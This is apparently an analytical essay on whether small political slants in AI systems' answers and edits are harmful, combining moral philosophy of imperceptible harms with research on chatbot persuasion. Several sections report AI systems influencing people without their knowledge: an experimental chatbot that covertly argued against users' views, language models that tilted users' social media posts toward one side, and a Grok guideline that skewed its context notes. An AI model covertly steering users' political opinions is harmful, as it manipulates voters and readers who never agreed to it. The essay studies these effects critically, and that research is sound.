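How much a chance of 2 in 100 million matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the rail lines would leave the region $1 billion worse off. In the even race, the expected harm of one slanted answer is $20, which could easily be more than the answer is worth to the user. With a reliable lead of 800,000 votes, the expected harm is less than a cent.

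The $20 figure is correct only if Yes is certainly the worse result. Hedden notes that we must discount the chance that a vote matters by any doubt about which side is better. If there is a 60% chance that the lines would lose $1 billion and a 40% chance that they would gain as much, the expected harm of an answer in the even race falls from $20 to $4. If the chances are equal, it falls to zero, although voters might still object to the slant for other reasons.

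But the benefit to the user may not belong in the comparison. Kagan compares each act with its alternative, and the assistant could instead give a balanced answer that tells the user just as much about the rail lines. The company therefore has to weigh the expected harm against the cost of finding and correcting the slant. With the 60% and 40% chances, the expected harm of all two million answers is $8 million in the even race, which would justify a good deal of testing, and about $2,700 with the reliable lead, which would justify very little.

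In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky doubts that expected-value calculations like these can give plausible verdicts on single acts. She compares two drivers. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies often and takes her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment, mostly cycles or takes public transport, and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. On a particular Sunday, their drives might produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure. The expected-value approach must then treat the drives alike. If the chance of doing serious harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure, neither woman does anything wrong, and Ms. Lavish may keep living as she does. If the chance is large enough, Ms. Green's rare outing is wrong too. Nefsky finds both conclusions hard to believe.

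A defender could say that Ms. Green acts wrongly but much less often. Nefsky answers that Ms. Green doesn't seem to be doing anything wrong. Assessing each woman's whole way of life instead of each drive might help, but on the standard version of the theory, a pattern of acts can't be wrong unless at least some of the acts in it are. Nefsky suggests that people have what she calls an imperfect obligation, which requires them to avoid the harmful kind of act enough of the time but doesn't forbid it on any particular occasion.

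The same problem arises for answers about the referendum. Suppose a librarian gives one reader an answer with the same slant as the assistant's. The librarian is like Ms. Green and the assistant is like Ms. Lavish, but each of their answers has the same 2 in 100 million chance of changing the result. An imperfect obligation would allow either of them to put Yes first on a given occasion, but would require the assistant to keep its slant small across all its answers.

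But Nefsky's objection is weaker here than in her own example. Ms. Green would have to give up a day in the woods, while the librarian would give up almost nothing by giving a balanced answer. So it isn't very demanding to hold that even one slanted answer is slightly wrong if an equally useful balanced one was available.

Climate change also raises a problem about timing that a referendum avoids. Budolfson has argued that a single drive can at most cause a threshold to be crossed imperceptibly sooner, because other people's emissions would soon have crossed it anyway. Nefsky allows an exception if global emissions happen to peak exactly at a threshold, but she thinks this is very unlikely. A referendum has a deadline, so if Yes is one vote short when the polls close, nobody can supply that vote the next day.

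### Must there always be a trigger?

Public opinion has no deadline and no official threshold. If voters come to think slightly better of rail projects, politicians may propose more of them and opponents may be slower to speak up, but this doesn't happen at any particular number of changed minds. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell discusses Nefsky's distinction between an extremely small chance of making a difference, as in voting, and a chance of making a tiny difference. A slanted answer may have both kinds of effect, but the calculation for the referendum covers only the extremely small chance of making a difference.

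Kagan thought he could extend his argument to every case in which the harm consists in how people feel, because such cases must contain triggers too. He discusses a version of Parfit's torture machine with a thousand switches. Parfit accepts that a pain can get worse without feeling any different, so he can say that each switch does a little unnoticed harm. Kagan finds this hard to believe, and argues instead that at least one switch must change how the victim feels. If asked whether he is in pain, the victim would say no with no switches on and yes with all thousand on. His answer could never change if each state felt exactly like the one before it.

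The change might be very slight, such as the victim reporting mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. He might not notice it when he compares two neighbouring states directly, but only when he compares each with a third. For example, state 66 might feel the same as having no switches on, while state 67 feels different. Kagan concludes that someone who flips a switch without knowing where the triggers are risks hurting the victim, just as someone who buys a chicken risks causing harm.

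In a reply also published in 2011, Nefsky objected that Kagan was assuming an answer to the sorites paradox, the puzzle about vague words in which losing one more hair never seems to make a man bald. Philosophers disagree about how to solve it, so Kagan can't just assume that some particular step makes the difference. Chappell, in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), quotes Nefsky's example of a village whose anglers each take one fish too many. The fish population loses its ability to recover, but there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can recover and one that can't, so there may be no single fish whose removal makes the difference.

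Nefsky also questioned whether a change in the victim's answers shows that a switch caused it. If a machine registers only whole kilovolts and someone raises the voltage a nanovolt at a time, the reading at some point jumps from 0 to 1. But once the voltage is close enough, a fluctuation in the machine or the room may cause the jump, which might have happened without the last nanovolt. The victim's answer could change in a similar way. Hedden agrees that verbal reports are weak evidence, since they might reflect something like tissue damage as well as how the pain feels.

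Chappell thinks both examples still contain harmful steps. Although "healthy" is a vague description of a fish population, the number of young fish isn't vague, and each fish the anglers take (or every few) leaves the population a little less able to recover. If the machine's fluctuation is held fixed, there must still be some lowest voltage at which the reading would have jumped, so one of the added nanovolts was necessary, even if it wasn't the last.

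A close referendum resembles the kilovolt machine, because lost ballots and counting errors can be larger than the margin. If Chappell is right, a single vote can still decide the result, because for any given set of errors, some number of Yes votes is just enough to win. The errors only make the margin harder to predict.

Hedden offers a better argument than Kagan's for the claim that some switch makes a difference. Like Parfit's, it relies on a comparison that carries over from each pair of states to the next, in this case "exactly as painful as". If the last state is more painful than the first, the states can't all be exactly as painful as their neighbours, whatever the victim reports. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, similarly argues that the theories of vagueness he considers best all imply a threshold in every case of collective harm. One of these theories holds that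 vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. But the threshold may be imperceptible, and if only perceptible differences matter, as Kagan assumes about pain, then crossing it does no harm.

Chappell's answer to Nefsky is the most promising one for public opinion. A debate may have no definite point at which it stops being fair, but each slanted answer could still make it a little less fair. Nefsky has an example that casts doubt on this. Two communities have equal claims to a large supply of water, and one gets a few drops too many. It is hard to believe that this makes the division any less fair, because fairness seems to require only roughly equal shares. Chappell replies that perfect equality might be fairest, so that every extra drop makes the division slightly less fair, but he admits that this case is more compelling than the others. If a fair debate needs only rough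 balance, one more slanted answer may not make it less fair, although two million might.

### Outcomes that nobody can rank

Even if some step must make a difference, it needn't make things worse. Hedden explains this with outcomes that are on a par, meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't exactly equal. A job in philosophy and a job in journalism may be like this. Another $100 makes the philosophy job better, but doesn't necessarily make it better than the journalism job. If the two jobs had been exactly equal, the extra $100 would have made the philosophy job the better one.

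Now suppose successive switches on the torture machine alternate between burning and throbbing pain. Each switch makes the pain slightly more intense but also changes its type, and a slightly stronger burning pain is on a par with a slightly weaker throbbing one. No switch leaves the victim worse off than he was just before it, but by the end he is in agony. This isn't a triggering case, so Kagan can't object that a switch might be the one that makes things worse.

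Hedden's solution is to compare the chances of each outcome. Suppose you have no idea how many other people will flip their switches. As in Elga's lottery, flipping yours then replaces a small chance of almost no pain with the same chance of agony and leaves the other chances as they were. Flipping is therefore worse, however burning is ranked against throbbing pain. Hedden appeals to a principle called Prospectism, which permits an act only if there is some way of filling in the missing rankings on which no alternative has a higher expected value, so it forbids flipping the switch. Other philosophers reject Prospectism. Miriam Schoenfield has defended a principle that permits flipping, because you can be certain that neither choice will turn out better than the other.

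A slanted answer that gives the benefit in minutes and the drawback as a percentage could easily be on a par with a balanced one, because the user may understand one side better and the other less well. A long series of such answers could still leave the public with a badly distorted picture.

Hedden's argument would count against each of these answers, but only for someone who has no idea how many others there will be. Prospectism permits flipping the switch when you know exactly how many other people will flip theirs, and may permit it when you have a fair idea. A company can count its assistant's answers, but it would be strange if finding two million similar answers in its records made the slant in each one easier to defend. This is a reason to doubt that we should assess a single answer by its expected value when the harm has no threshold.

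*Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a recent paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, offers a different explanation for cases in which there may be no fact about whether one act makes a difference. It proposes that people have a reason not to make a harm more secure, meaning roughly that the harm could less easily have failed to happen. This reason can apply even when the act doesn't decide the outcome or straightforwardly change its probability.

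The referendum that Yes won by 8,000 votes shows the idea most clearly. Defeating the measure would have required 4,000 voters to switch back to No, or only 3,999 if one of the changed votes had stayed with No. So each answer that changed a vote made the result slightly more secure, although none of them decided it. This gives a critic an objection to all 10,000 of those answers, which Parfit's principle did not. The same reasoning might apply to public opinion, since a slight lean could make a popular view harder to dislodge even if the view didn't become popular at any definite moment.

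But everyone who voted Yes also made the result more secure, as did every accurate leaflet in favour of the rail lines. A critic would still have to explain why an assistant should avoid doing this when voters and campaigners needn't. And how much a lean adds to the security of a result or an opinion depends on how far such answers move their readers.

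## An eight-week experiment with a chatbot that argued covertly

Most experiments on AI persuasion have people talk with a chatbot that openly argues with them, then measure whether their views have changed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment that was closer to everyday use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

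Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes vary), or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

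The one-point figure is only a rough conversion. The open conversation had about ten times the effect of covert argument on the attitude scale, but about twenty times the effect on the yes-or-no question. If both attitude shifts had converted to yes-or-no answers at the same rate, covert argument would have shifted those answers by about two points.

The result also depends on both how persuasive the chatbot was and how often it had a chance to argue for the policy. Suppose the policy came up with only one participant in ten, and the other nine were unaffected. An average shift of 0.034 would then mean a shift of 0.34 among the people who discussed it, about the same as in the open conversation. If the policy came up with everyone every week, covert argument must be very weak. This difference matters for the referendum example because all two million users in it have asked about the measure.

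As in Parfit's torture case, many small pushes act on the same person. But here even their total effect after eight weeks is probably too small for that person to notice. If covert argument on this scale does any harm, it must be through the combined effect on many people.

### Effects that users or studies miss

An effect can be imperceptible because the person affected doesn't notice it, which is the sense that matters in Parfit's case, or because a study is too small to detect it. Neither implies the other. If a chatbot completely changed the mind of one user in 200, that user might well notice, but a survey of a thousand people could easily miss the effect. If the chatbot instead shifted every user's opinion very slightly, no user would notice, but a large enough study could measure the change.

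Researchers usually want a study to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. To compare two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. With d = 0.034, that is about 13,600 people per group. Because d is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many.

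| Effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.36 standard deviations | 120 |
| 0.20 standard deviations | 390 |
| 0.034 standard deviations | 13,600 |
| From 50% to 51% voting Yes | 39,000 |
| From 50% to 50.5% voting Yes | 157,000 |

Many persuasion studies are designed to detect much larger effects than Kalla found for covert argument. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment on telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, assumed an effect of 0.20 in some of its planning simulations.

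If Kalla's three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. Researchers need fewer people if they measure attitudes beforehand and adjust for them, because much of the variation between people existed before the experiment. If attitudes before and after correlate at 0.8, the number needed to detect an effect of 0.034 falls from 13,600 to about 4,900 per group. At a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about 2,600, which is still more than twice the size of Kalla's groups.

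On the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.8 would give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.09 standard deviations. The interval would exclude zero only if the correlation were above about 0.92. These are estimates from the sample size, and Kalla's own interval may differ because it depends on the details of his analysis. They suggest that the experiment was large enough to show that covert argument did far less than the open conversation, but perhaps not large enough to distinguish a small effect from none.

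That would be a weak basis for the no-difference argument. An interval from −0.02 to 0.09 is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect more than twice as large as Kalla's estimate. The company behind a popular assistant could run a much larger study than most outside researchers. With two million users, it could fill both groups in the last row of the table several times over, although it would still need to find out how people voted.

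### One point among two million users

If each of the two million users in the referendum example became one percentage point more likely to vote Yes, we would expect 20,000 extra Yes votes. This is twice the number assumed so far, and it would raise the chance of changing the result of an even race from about 4% to about 8%.

But Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever view each participant already held, so its effects could cancel out. Suppose a million users support the rail lines, a million oppose them, and the chatbot brings 1% of each group over to the other side. Twenty thousand people change their minds, but the totals stay the same. If one side starts ahead, this kind of covert argument pulls opinion towards an even split. With 1.2 million supporters and 800,000 opponents, the same 1% shift would move 12,000 people out of the Yes side and 8,000 into it, a net loss of only 4,000.

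A slant towards Yes wouldn't cancel out in this way, but it might have little effect on people who already planned to vote Yes. If the one-point shift applied only to a million opponents, Yes would gain 10,000 votes, the same number as in the original example.

Kalla's chatbot also differs from the assistant in the example because it had instructions to argue. Secretly arguing against a user's views is manipulative, so its answers weren't individually acceptable, even if a reviewer who didn't know about the instructions might have passed some of them. An unintended lean plausibly persuades people less than a deliberate attempt does, but this isn't certain, since people may resist an argument when they recognise one and trust an answer that looks balanced. Experiments with unmodified chatbots can test this more directly.

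### Why one open conversation did more

Secrecy probably doesn't explain why the covert arguments had so little effect. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, found that telling participants the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. Neither finding suggests that openness makes a chatbot more persuasive.

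A more likely explanation is that an open conversation gives the chatbot a chance to argue for its position. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a set of four experiments first released in June. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

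The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and spent an average of eight hours researching them. They moved participants 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved them a further 4.6. In a separate experiment, AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. (These are average movements on a 100-point scale, so they aren't comparable with Kalla's 21 points, which describe how many people gave a different answer to a yes-or-no question.)

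The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, which didn't significantly improve their results. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

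It is less clear how much information a chatbot needs. In *Just the Facts*, roughly halving the length of the AI's replies made no credible difference to their persuasive effect, but telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument greatly weakened that effect. So a few good facts may be enough, at least for conspiracy beliefs. A chatbot that has to wait for a topic to come up and then avoid attracting attention may struggle to supply even a few.

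Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Checking an answer for accuracy therefore protects users from false claims, but a one-sided selection of true claims may still shift their opinions.

The open conversation may also have looked stronger because it came after the weeks of ordinary use, leaving its effect little time to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations, the effect of AI on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A single conversation in January may therefore have little effect on a November referendum, but a voter who consults an assistant the night before has almost no time to forget what it told her.

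### Getting people to listen

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Zhongren Chen and colleagues distinguish two steps in persuading the public, receiving a message and accepting it. The average effect on a population is the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its average effect on those people. In most experiments, close to 100% of participants receive the message because they are paid to take part.

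Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. The political scientist Ethan Porter, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, likewise expects that it will be very hard to get people to engage with these chatbots at all outside experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this, noting that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does and that their participants' 14-minute conversations would be hard to reproduce without paying people.

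*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign that ran into this problem in the 2026 US midterms. It used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, but only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded. At that rate, a campaign that texted two million people would get replies from about 34,000. Even if the chatbot had the full 21-point effect of Kalla's open conversation on those who replied, which is a very generous assumption, it would change about 7,000 minds.

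A one-point shift among two million people who already use an assistant would change 20,000 people. This assistant is far less persuasive than the campaign's chatbot, but it reaches all two million because they started the conversation. The exposure argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that campaign chatbots will transform elections, but not to dismiss a slant in an assistant that many voters consult. Lack of exposure still limits the assistant's influence on people who never ask it about politics.

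Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the price of reaching people is included. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that they also found traditional methods currently easier to scale up. A company whose assistant already has millions of users doesn't have to pay to reach them, and may not know that it is persuading anyone.

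### Is the risk overstated?

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked well in practice, election results would show it. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is some evidence against a large effect from those adverts, but little evidence about small effects. The slant in the referendum example shifts the margin by only 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to detect when the polling error is twenty times as large.

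Kalla's experiment is better evidence because it compares randomly assigned groups. Its results make it seem unlikely that a chatbot could covertly persuade most of its users to support a policy they oppose. People whose fear of AI persuasion rests on results like the 21-point shift therefore have less reason to worry.

It also casts some doubt on the half-point effect of a single answer in the referendum example, which is half the effect of eight weeks of covert argument from Kalla's chatbot. If a single answer had an effect of only a tenth of a point, the two million answers would produce 2,000 extra Yes votes, and would change the result only if No would otherwise have won by fewer than 4,000 votes out of ten million.

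But the half point could still be realistic if the economic policy rarely came up in Kalla's experiment, or if people hold weaker views about an unfamiliar ballot measure than about the policy he chose. The users in the example also sought out information about the measure, often shortly before voting, so they may pay more attention to the answer than someone who comes across an argument in passing.

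Kalla may be right that survey experiments overstate how far chatbots will move individual people, but a small shift across millions of users could still affect a close vote. That depends largely on whether the small effects push opinion in the same direction. If two rival campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots, much of their influence may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies building the models could still favor one side, for example by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A lean in one widely used assistant could have a similar effect even if no one decided on it.

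## AI edits to social media posts and people who never used the tool

In the referendum example and in Kalla's experiment, a slant directly influences only people who use the chatbot. An AI tool that edits social media posts can also influence people who read the edited posts but have never used the tool. LinkedIn offered a tool like this for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI edits to social media posts consistently lean one way, then modelled how such a lean would affect opinion on a social network.

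### How the edits changed the posts

The researchers asked nine language models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) to improve real Twitter posts on six subjects and to turn single-sentence arguments on eight subjects, such as gun control, into posts. They always instructed the model to keep the user's voice and meaning.

Five text classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For example, one person had posted, with a feminist hashtag, that trying to make the world better for everyone apparently made them ugly. The post scored 0.70 on feminism. A Llama model rewrote it to say that the author was proud to stand up for equality and "unapologetically beautiful", and this version scored 0.97. A reviewer who saw only the second post would have no reason to object to it.

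Few people would publish an edit that contradicted them, so the main analysis included only edits that stayed on the author's side. Even among these, Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favour" on five of the six Twitter subjects and towards "against" on the sixth, atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though a few of their shifts were too small to distinguish from chance.

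Most of the edits that switched sides went in the direction of the slant. The table shows how often this happened with Gemma and with OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.6 Luna. The last two rows come from the drafting task.

| Subject | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
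| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

A company that asks a model for its opinions may miss such a slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinions the models expressed directly and the slant in their edits. For example, the models wrote favourable statements about atheism but tended to edit posts against it.

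The classifiers matched human labels for about 87% of the Twitter posts, so some of the apparent switches are probably errors. The classifiers might also score a cheerful tone as support. As a check, the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, and the scores moved in the expected directions. That suggests the scores track opinion, although human raters would give a better estimate of the slant's size.

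### How a small slant can grow

This illustration uses invented numbers. Everyone has an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, people form a new opinion that is 20% their own starting view and 80% the average of the posts they read. An AI shifts every post upwards by 0.01. Everyone's posts are read equally widely, so the average opinion would stay the same without the AI.

In the first round, the average post is 0.01 higher than it would have been, so the average opinion rises by 80% of that, or 0.008. People then write their next posts from these higher opinions, and the AI adds another 0.01. The posts are now 0.018 higher, and opinions rise to 0.0144 above where they started.

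| Round | Rise in the average post | Rise in the average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Eventually | 0.050 | 0.040 |

The rise slows because people's starting views keep pulling them back. It stops when opinions have risen by 0.04, four times the slant in each edit. At that point posts are 0.05 higher, and 80% of 0.05 is 0.04, so opinions stay where they are.

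The final shift is larger than the slant only if people give other people's posts more weight than their own starting views. With equal weights, the shift would be the same size as the slant. If people gave their starting views 80% of the weight, the shift would be a quarter the size of the slant.

In this illustration, a person's opinion depends on the posts they read, not on the edits to their own posts. If only two million of the ten million voters in the referendum example use the tool, and everyone posts equally often and reads the same mix of posts, the edits shift the average post by 0.002. The average opinion then settles 0.008 higher, and the eight million people who never used the tool move as far as the two million who did.

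### The equations and the simulations

Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of opinion formation that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Their version is:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i · x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) · Σ_j W_ij · y_j(t)

x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and λ_i is their stubbornness, the weight they give their starting view. W_ij is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, and y_j(t) is person j's opinion as it appears after the AI edits it. If the AI changes nothing, the equation is the same as in the original model.

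The illustration adds the same amount to every post. The paper's mathematical analysis instead assumes that the AI pulls each opinion x partway towards a fixed point ν, so the edited opinion is m·x + (1 − m)·ν, with m between 0 and 1. The researchers compare this to giving everyone an invisible neighbour whose opinion never changes.

If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence, the final shift in the average opinion is:

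(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × B

B is the average slant that a single round of edits would add to people's starting opinions. The network amplifies it whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. For example, if λ is 0.2, m is 0.95, ν is 0.7 and the average starting opinion is 0.5, then B is 0.01, as in the illustration. The final shift is about 0.033 instead of 0.04 because the pull weakens as opinions approach 0.7.

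The researchers also ran simulations on real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus, using the slants they had measured in Gemma's edits. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million links. In one set of runs, 40% of users initially leaned in favour of abortion and 60% leaned against it. The average opinion stayed against abortion without the AI, but became more favourable as the share of users whose posts Gemma edited increased.

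Across a range of settings, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off slant, though a ratio can be high partly because the one-off slant is small. The shift itself was greatest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI's slant favoured the smaller side.

### Simulated and observed opinion change

These simulations used real posts, edits and network links, but they didn't track changes in real people's opinions. The researchers assigned starting opinions at random and chose how stubborn people would be. How much a slant grows depends heavily on that stubbornness, which nobody has measured for users of these networks.

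Tsirtsis and colleagues reply that the Friedkin–Johnsen model has matched real opinion change in earlier studies. But those studies tested the model without AI edits, and some looked at small groups such as book clubs, where people probably influence one another more than strangers do online. The researchers also tried a version in which people's stubbornness and use of the AI varied over time. The average opinion still moved in the direction of the slant, and it moved further when people with strong views were less likely to use the AI. They accept that measuring the effect would take a large study on a real platform.

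The evidence that edited text affects individual readers is better. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from each writer's rating, notes or full paragraph. Readers who didn't know an AI was involved judged the writers of the AI-assisted versions to be 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident.

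In a follow-up with 7,996 new readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved people's opinions 1.4 points further than the human ones did. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed this least. That doesn't prove the distortion of how writers came across caused the extra persuasion, because the AI changed weak writing the most, and weak writing is easier to make more persuasive.

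These readers moved towards whatever position the paragraph took, so the effects could cancel out unless the edits lean one way, as the edits Tsirtsis and colleagues studied did. For the shift to grow, readers would also have to pass their slightly changed opinions on to others, and the only evidence for that step comes from the model.

### Authors who agree and readers who don't know

An author who clicks a button to improve a post has asked for the edit and can review it before publishing, but the post's readers haven't agreed to it. They may think they are reading a friend's own words and trust them more than they would trust a chatbot's.

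People who never used the tool can't adjust for a bias they don't know about. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people discussed misconceptions with ChatGPT and were less persuaded when they perceived it as politically biased. Someone who thinks an assistant is biased can discount what it tells them or stop using it. But a reader who dislikes AI edits can avoid them only by leaving the platform or working out which posts contain them. Whether this wrongs the reader depends on whether anyone owed them unedited posts, or at least a label on the edited ones.

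The author's agreement may also be weaker evidence of their views than it seems. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Yet the AI made their political views look more extreme, and most of them disliked the idea of an AI doing that. Warning a new group of writers about this had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it.

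Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration either. The researchers cut it by more than half by generating several drafts and automatically selecting the one predicted to distort the writer's position least, but writers then preferred the AI's version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. So a company that fixes the problem may have a less popular product. The writer gets a clearer and more confident post, while some of the harm from exaggeration falls on readers, who aren't the tool's customers.

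It is hard to blame authors for the joint effect, even under the fuller version of Parfit's set-of-acts principle, because each author sees one edit and cannot know that thousands of others lean in the same direction. The platform can discover this by comparing the edits.

With a label, readers would at least know that an AI was involved, but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European law requires one. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The researchers think this rule will rarely apply to platforms.

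### Effects on the writers themselves

The model also leaves out any effect the AI has on the people who write with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. As the others typed, they got suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to argue for one side.

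People who got favourable suggestions were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and critical suggestions had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed found its suggestions unbalanced.

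Some of the same researchers later studied how this happens. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began judging the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then built on them. Topics that came up in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control, because they could always change the text.

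A larger study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, extended the earlier result to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the study involved more than 2,500 people, and biased suggestions moved their opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift.

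This shift is far bigger than the one Kalla found after eight weeks of covert argument, perhaps because everyone in the co-writing experiments had to think and write about the subject. An unintended slant in an ordinary editing tool might shift opinions much less.

### An instruction behind a slant on X

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the Grok model to give readers background on a post. The reader chooses to use the AI, and the post's author may never know.

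X had published the instructions it gives Grok, so the researchers could reproduce the feature. They used 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok produced three points of context for each post, and the researchers ran this five times, which gave 1,170 points. A GPT model then classified each point as for, against or neutral.

Of the points Grok made about posts supporting abortion rights, 35% agreed with the post and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion, most of the points agreed with the post and 4% opposed it. Grok supported anti-abortion posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often than posts supporting abortion rights, after adjustment for repeated measurements.

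They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Only one significantly increased the slant. It was an instruction to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for unafraid to express unpopular opinions.) Without this guideline, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

The posts were from 2016 and covered one subject, and the researchers didn't test whether the explanations changed anyone's mind. People could also disagree about whether Grok should support both sides equally often, because the relevant facts may differ from post to post. But the guideline's effect doesn't depend on the answer, since the researchers compared explanations of the same posts with and without it.

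X may not have intended this slant, but it wrote the guideline and can change it.

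## Conversations on 65 policy proposals, and when a shift in opinion is a harm

An AI that leans towards one side hasn't necessarily harmed anyone. A voter who learns something about a policy and changes her mind may be better off, and the same could be true of a whole electorate. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed a way to tell good influence from bad. They measured how conversations with ordinary chatbots changed people's opinions, then compared the changes with those in deliberative polls, in which members of the public study and discuss a policy before giving their final view.

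### How the conversations changed people's views

The experiment involved 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals on 12 topics, such as tax reform, voting rules and energy. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek's V3.1.

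About three quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone. Their only instruction for the policy conversations was not to reveal their name or maker. The suggested opening message asked for a discussion partner to help the participant explore their own views. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

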